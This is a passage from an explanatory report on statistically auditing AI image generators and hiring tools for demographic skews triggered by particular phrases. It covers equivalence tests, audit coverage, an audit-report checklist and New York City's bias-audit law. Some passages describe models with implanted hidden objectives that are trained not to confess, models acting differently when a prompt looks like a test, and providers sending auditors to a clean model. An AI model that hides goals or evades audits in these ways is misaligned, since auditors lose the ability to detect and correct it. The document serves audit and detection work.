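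| Reliable records describe a change and its intended demographic effect | Someone deliberately sought that effect; whether it was harmful is a separate question |

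## What a clean result shows and how to judge an audit report

Many audits find no clear difference, but a small audit can miss a real skew, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no skew", though readers often take it that way. Suppose an auditor makes 1,250 pictures with "annual report" in the prompt and 1,250 with "training manual", and women appear in 27.5% of the first set and 30% of the second. The drop of 2.5 points isn't significant (p is about 0.17), but 2.5 is halfway between 0 and 5, so the data fit a true drop of 5 points about as well as they fit no drop.

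### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the phrase has an effect at least as large as some stated margin, and the auditor can clear the model only if the data rule this out. With a margin of 5 points, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the true change is above −5 points and one for whether it is below +5. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the change lies within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between −5 and +5 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the 5% level of each test.

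Suppose women appear in exactly 30% of both sets. The standard error of the difference is:

> √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,250) ≈ 1.83 percentage points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 3 points, either side of zero. The audit therefore rules out shifts of more than about 3 points for this phrase in scenes like the ones it used. It provides no evidence about other phrases or other contexts. An observed difference of zero means much less in a smaller audit:

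| Pictures per phrase | Shifts ruled out by an observed difference of zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 10.7 points |
| 1,250 | More than 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | More than 1.1 points |

These figures assume that the pictures are independent and the labels are correct. Subtracting the effect in a reference model raises the middle figure to 4.3 points, because the extra measurements add random error. The plan for "annual report", with 9,480 pictures, would bring it back to about 3 points.

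With an ordinary significance test, a developer who wants a clean result benefits from making few pictures, since a small sample rarely gives a significant difference. With an equivalence test at a 5-point margin, this generator could never pass on 100 pictures per phrase. Even with 1,250 per phrase, a generator with no trigger effect would pass only about 72% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,440. The auditor has to fix the margin in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did before ruling out a ranking penalty in hiring.

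A generator can pass the test even if the effect isn't zero. One with a true fall of 2 points would pass about half the time with 1,250 pictures per phrase, and almost always with 10,000. Passing is the right outcome if a 2-point fall is too small to matter.

### Size and coverage

A tight interval limits how large a skew can be in the contexts the auditor tested. Making more pictures of the same scenes doesn't help the auditor estimate how many other contexts might contain a skew.

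Suppose the auditor draws 300 contexts at random from a long list and finds no strong skew in any of them. If a fraction *f* of the contexts on the list had a strong skew, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. For *f* = 1% this is 4.9%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the contexts have a strong skew. Dividing 3 by the number of contexts drawn gives approximately this limit. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 contexts.

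This calculation assumes that the auditor would have detected a strong skew in any context that had one. If the auditor would detect only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. The auditor needs about 60 pictures per phrase in each context, or 36,000 in total, to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 80% women after correcting for 300 tests. With that many pictures, the auditor would almost never detect a 5-point shift in a single context, so weak skews could be common even if strong ones are rare.

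The 1% limit also applies only to the prompts on the list. If those are all English prompts for single photographs, the audit doesn't cover prompts in Spanish, requests that include an uploaded picture, or long conversations in which the user mentioned an annual report twenty messages earlier. The audit will usually miss rare triggers that combine several conditions, even when they are on the list.

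Existing audits leave large gaps. Alexander and colleagues point out that prominent audits of language models' decisions examine high-stakes settings such as hiring and child protection, and that regulation also targets specified uses. A model that does well in these audits may have had little testing on everyday requests.

### Limits that a larger sample doesn't remove

A provider may give auditors a different system from the one other people use. Zhu and colleagues consider a provider that chooses, for each request, between the genuine model and an altered one. The choice can depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. If every request from an auditor goes to a clean model, collecting more pictures will not help the auditor detect a skew in the system other people use.

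A test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts like those of ordinary users is hard for a provider to spot. A trigger audit is easier to recognise because it sends hundreds of matched prompts and repeats each one. To make the audit less obvious, auditors can spread the requests over several accounts and weeks. They can also collect outputs from real users, whose requests a provider can't easily treat differently, but these users don't send matched prompts.

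A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, though the evidence is mixed on whether this changes demographic results. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some implanted behaviour can't feasibly be found from a model's outputs.

### What more access adds

With a copy of the weights, an auditor can run the model privately, so the provider can't reroute requests or change the model partway through. But the weights don't include hidden instructions or serving software, which can also cause skews. With the training data, the auditor can search for pictures of engineers whose captions mention annual reports. With logs of real requests, the auditor can learn which contexts people use and whether auditors received the same system as everyone else, provided that the logs are complete and genuine.

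Experiments with implanted behaviour give some idea of how much this helps. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. With one model and four teams, differences in skill could explain part of this result.

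A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit from internal access. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

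With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a black-box tool in which a second model wrote varied passages for the suspect model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals helped with some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but often made results worse on models with stronger training against confessing. The investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

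The two findings are compatible. The successful teams in 2025 had the training data, which none of the AI investigator's tools provided. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a small model by current standards, and a more capable one might use internal signals better. Even the best black-box tool required more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat service allows.

These success rates also indicate how much a failed search should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance starts at 10% and the investigator never accuses a clean model. If a search with ordinary chat finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6.7%. With the best tool, it falls to 4.5%. The benchmark can't show how often the investigator would accuse a clean model, because all 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour.

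Success rates may also depend on how researchers built the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, implanted demographic skews in medical models. One favoured diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favoured low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator's success in finding these skews varied with how closely the altered model otherwise resembled the original.

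The team found a similar pattern in 19 existing test models with harmless quirks. A tool that translates a model's internal signals into words revealed more about the quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An audit method's success rate on models damaged by clumsy training may therefore not apply to a carefully altered model.

### A checklist for audit reports

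Published audits often omit the estimate of variability that a reader needs to interpret a clean result. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the results came without one. They give the example of two tools that each select one group, on average, at 85% of the rate of the most selected group. A common US benchmark, the four-fifths rule, treats anything below 80% as a sign of unfairness. Although the two tools have the same average, the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below that line.

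| Item | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Dated evidence that the auditor fixed the phrases, outcome, direction and smallest important shift before making any outputs |
| Matched controls | Every phrase in every scene, and a reference model if the report alleges tampering |
| Placebo and planted control | Results for harmless changes of wording, and for a skew of known size |
| Labelling | Sensitivity and specificity for each phrase in each model, checked by people who couldn't see the prompts |
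| Clustered errors | The number of scenes as well as pictures, and intervals that allow for similarity within a scene |
| Multiple tests | A count of every comparison, including abandoned ones, and a correction for all of them |
| Smallest detectable shift | The shift that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting, and an interval for the result |
| Version and date | The exact model, settings and service, and when the test took place |
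| Materials | All prompts and outputs, including refusals and failed requests |

The confidence interval and the smallest detectable shift matter most when judging a clean result. Correcting for multiple tests protects against false accusations but also makes a clean result easier to obtain. An auditor who tests 1,000 phrases with 1,250 pictures each, and an equally large control set, can detect a 5-point fall for a single planned phrase. After a Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 phrases, the smallest detectable fall is about 8.5 points.

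Wilson and colleagues also recommend that assessors describe the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate as weak, moderate or strong. This is useful when an audit is precise but narrow. An interval from 10,000 pictures of one scene would be very tight, but it would give only weak knowledge about other scenes.

#### An invented report with three faults

> On 3 November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of an image generator against the model its developer built it from. We planned one comparison, "annual report" against "training manual". We put both phrases in the same 20 scenes and made 125 pictures per scene with each phrase in each model, 10,000 in all. Ten placebo comparisons showed nothing unusual, and we recovered a planted 10-point skew. A program labelled the pictures. People who couldn't see the prompts checked 500 of the "training manual" pictures from each model and found that the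 program's sensitivity was about 95% and its specificity about 97%. The excess trigger effect was −0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −3.5 to +2.5. Treating every picture as independent, we had 80% power to detect an excess of about 5 points. After seeing the results, we set 4 points as the smallest shift that matters. We conclude that the phrase causes no meaningful skew in scenes of this kind. All prompts and outputs are public.

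The auditors' most damaging mistake was treating 125 pictures of the same scene as independent. If the excess varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier plan, and pictures of the same scene have a correlation of 0.2, the correct interval runs from about −5.3 to +4.3. The audit then can't rule out a 5-point fall.

The auditors also checked the labels for only one phrase. Suppose the program correctly recognises 95% of women throughout, but its specificity in the suspect model drops from 97% to 94% when the prompt contains "annual report". The measured share of women would then fall by only 0.5 points, from 30.6% to 30.1%, even though the true share fell by about 3 points.

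The third fault is that the auditors chose the 4-point limit after seeing the results. Even their own interval would have failed a 3-point limit. Publishing the outputs lets other people fix the first two faults by recalculating the interval and checking more labels, but nobody can determine what limit the auditors would have chosen beforehand.

### New York City's bias-audit rule

Audits required by law can have a different purpose from those described so far. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers automated tools that play a major part in hiring or promotion decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment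 Decision Tools (Updated)*.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex category, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. The employer must publish the ratios, the number of applicants in each category and the source of the data. The rule doesn't set a minimum ratio or require a margin of error.

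Auditors normally use data from the tool's past use, sometimes combined from several employers. They may use test data only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rule doesn't require them to send matched applications or vary the wording of a job advertisement.

Such an audit would probably miss a skew that depends on a trigger. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), an impact ratio of 0.98. Suppose the tool halves women's chances when a job advertisement contains the words "annual report", and 2% of the women apply for such jobs. Women's overall selection rate would fall by about half a percentage point, and the ratio would fall to 0.97. With this many applicants, chance alone could move the ratio by about 0.08 either way.

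A matched audit of the same phrase would need only about 130 applications from each sex for each wording to have 80% power. The required audit would reveal the skew only if the phrase appeared in a large share of the advertisements. Even then, its ratio wouldn't show that the phrase caused the skew, because real men and women may apply with different qualifications.

The impact ratio can also miss skews in tools that give scores. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If the median is 50 and a trigger lowers some women's scores from 90 to 60, the ratio stays the same, although those women may lose their interviews. In a public comment on the draft rule, the auditing company Holistic AI warned that scores clustering around two separate values could also make the metric misleading.

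Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP agreed to most of the recommended changes. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect tougher enforcement because DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

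Stricter enforcement of the current rule would make impact ratios more reliable, but it would not require a test for triggers. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor could also compare matched applications with and without a suspected phrase, but an employer can comply without paying for that test.
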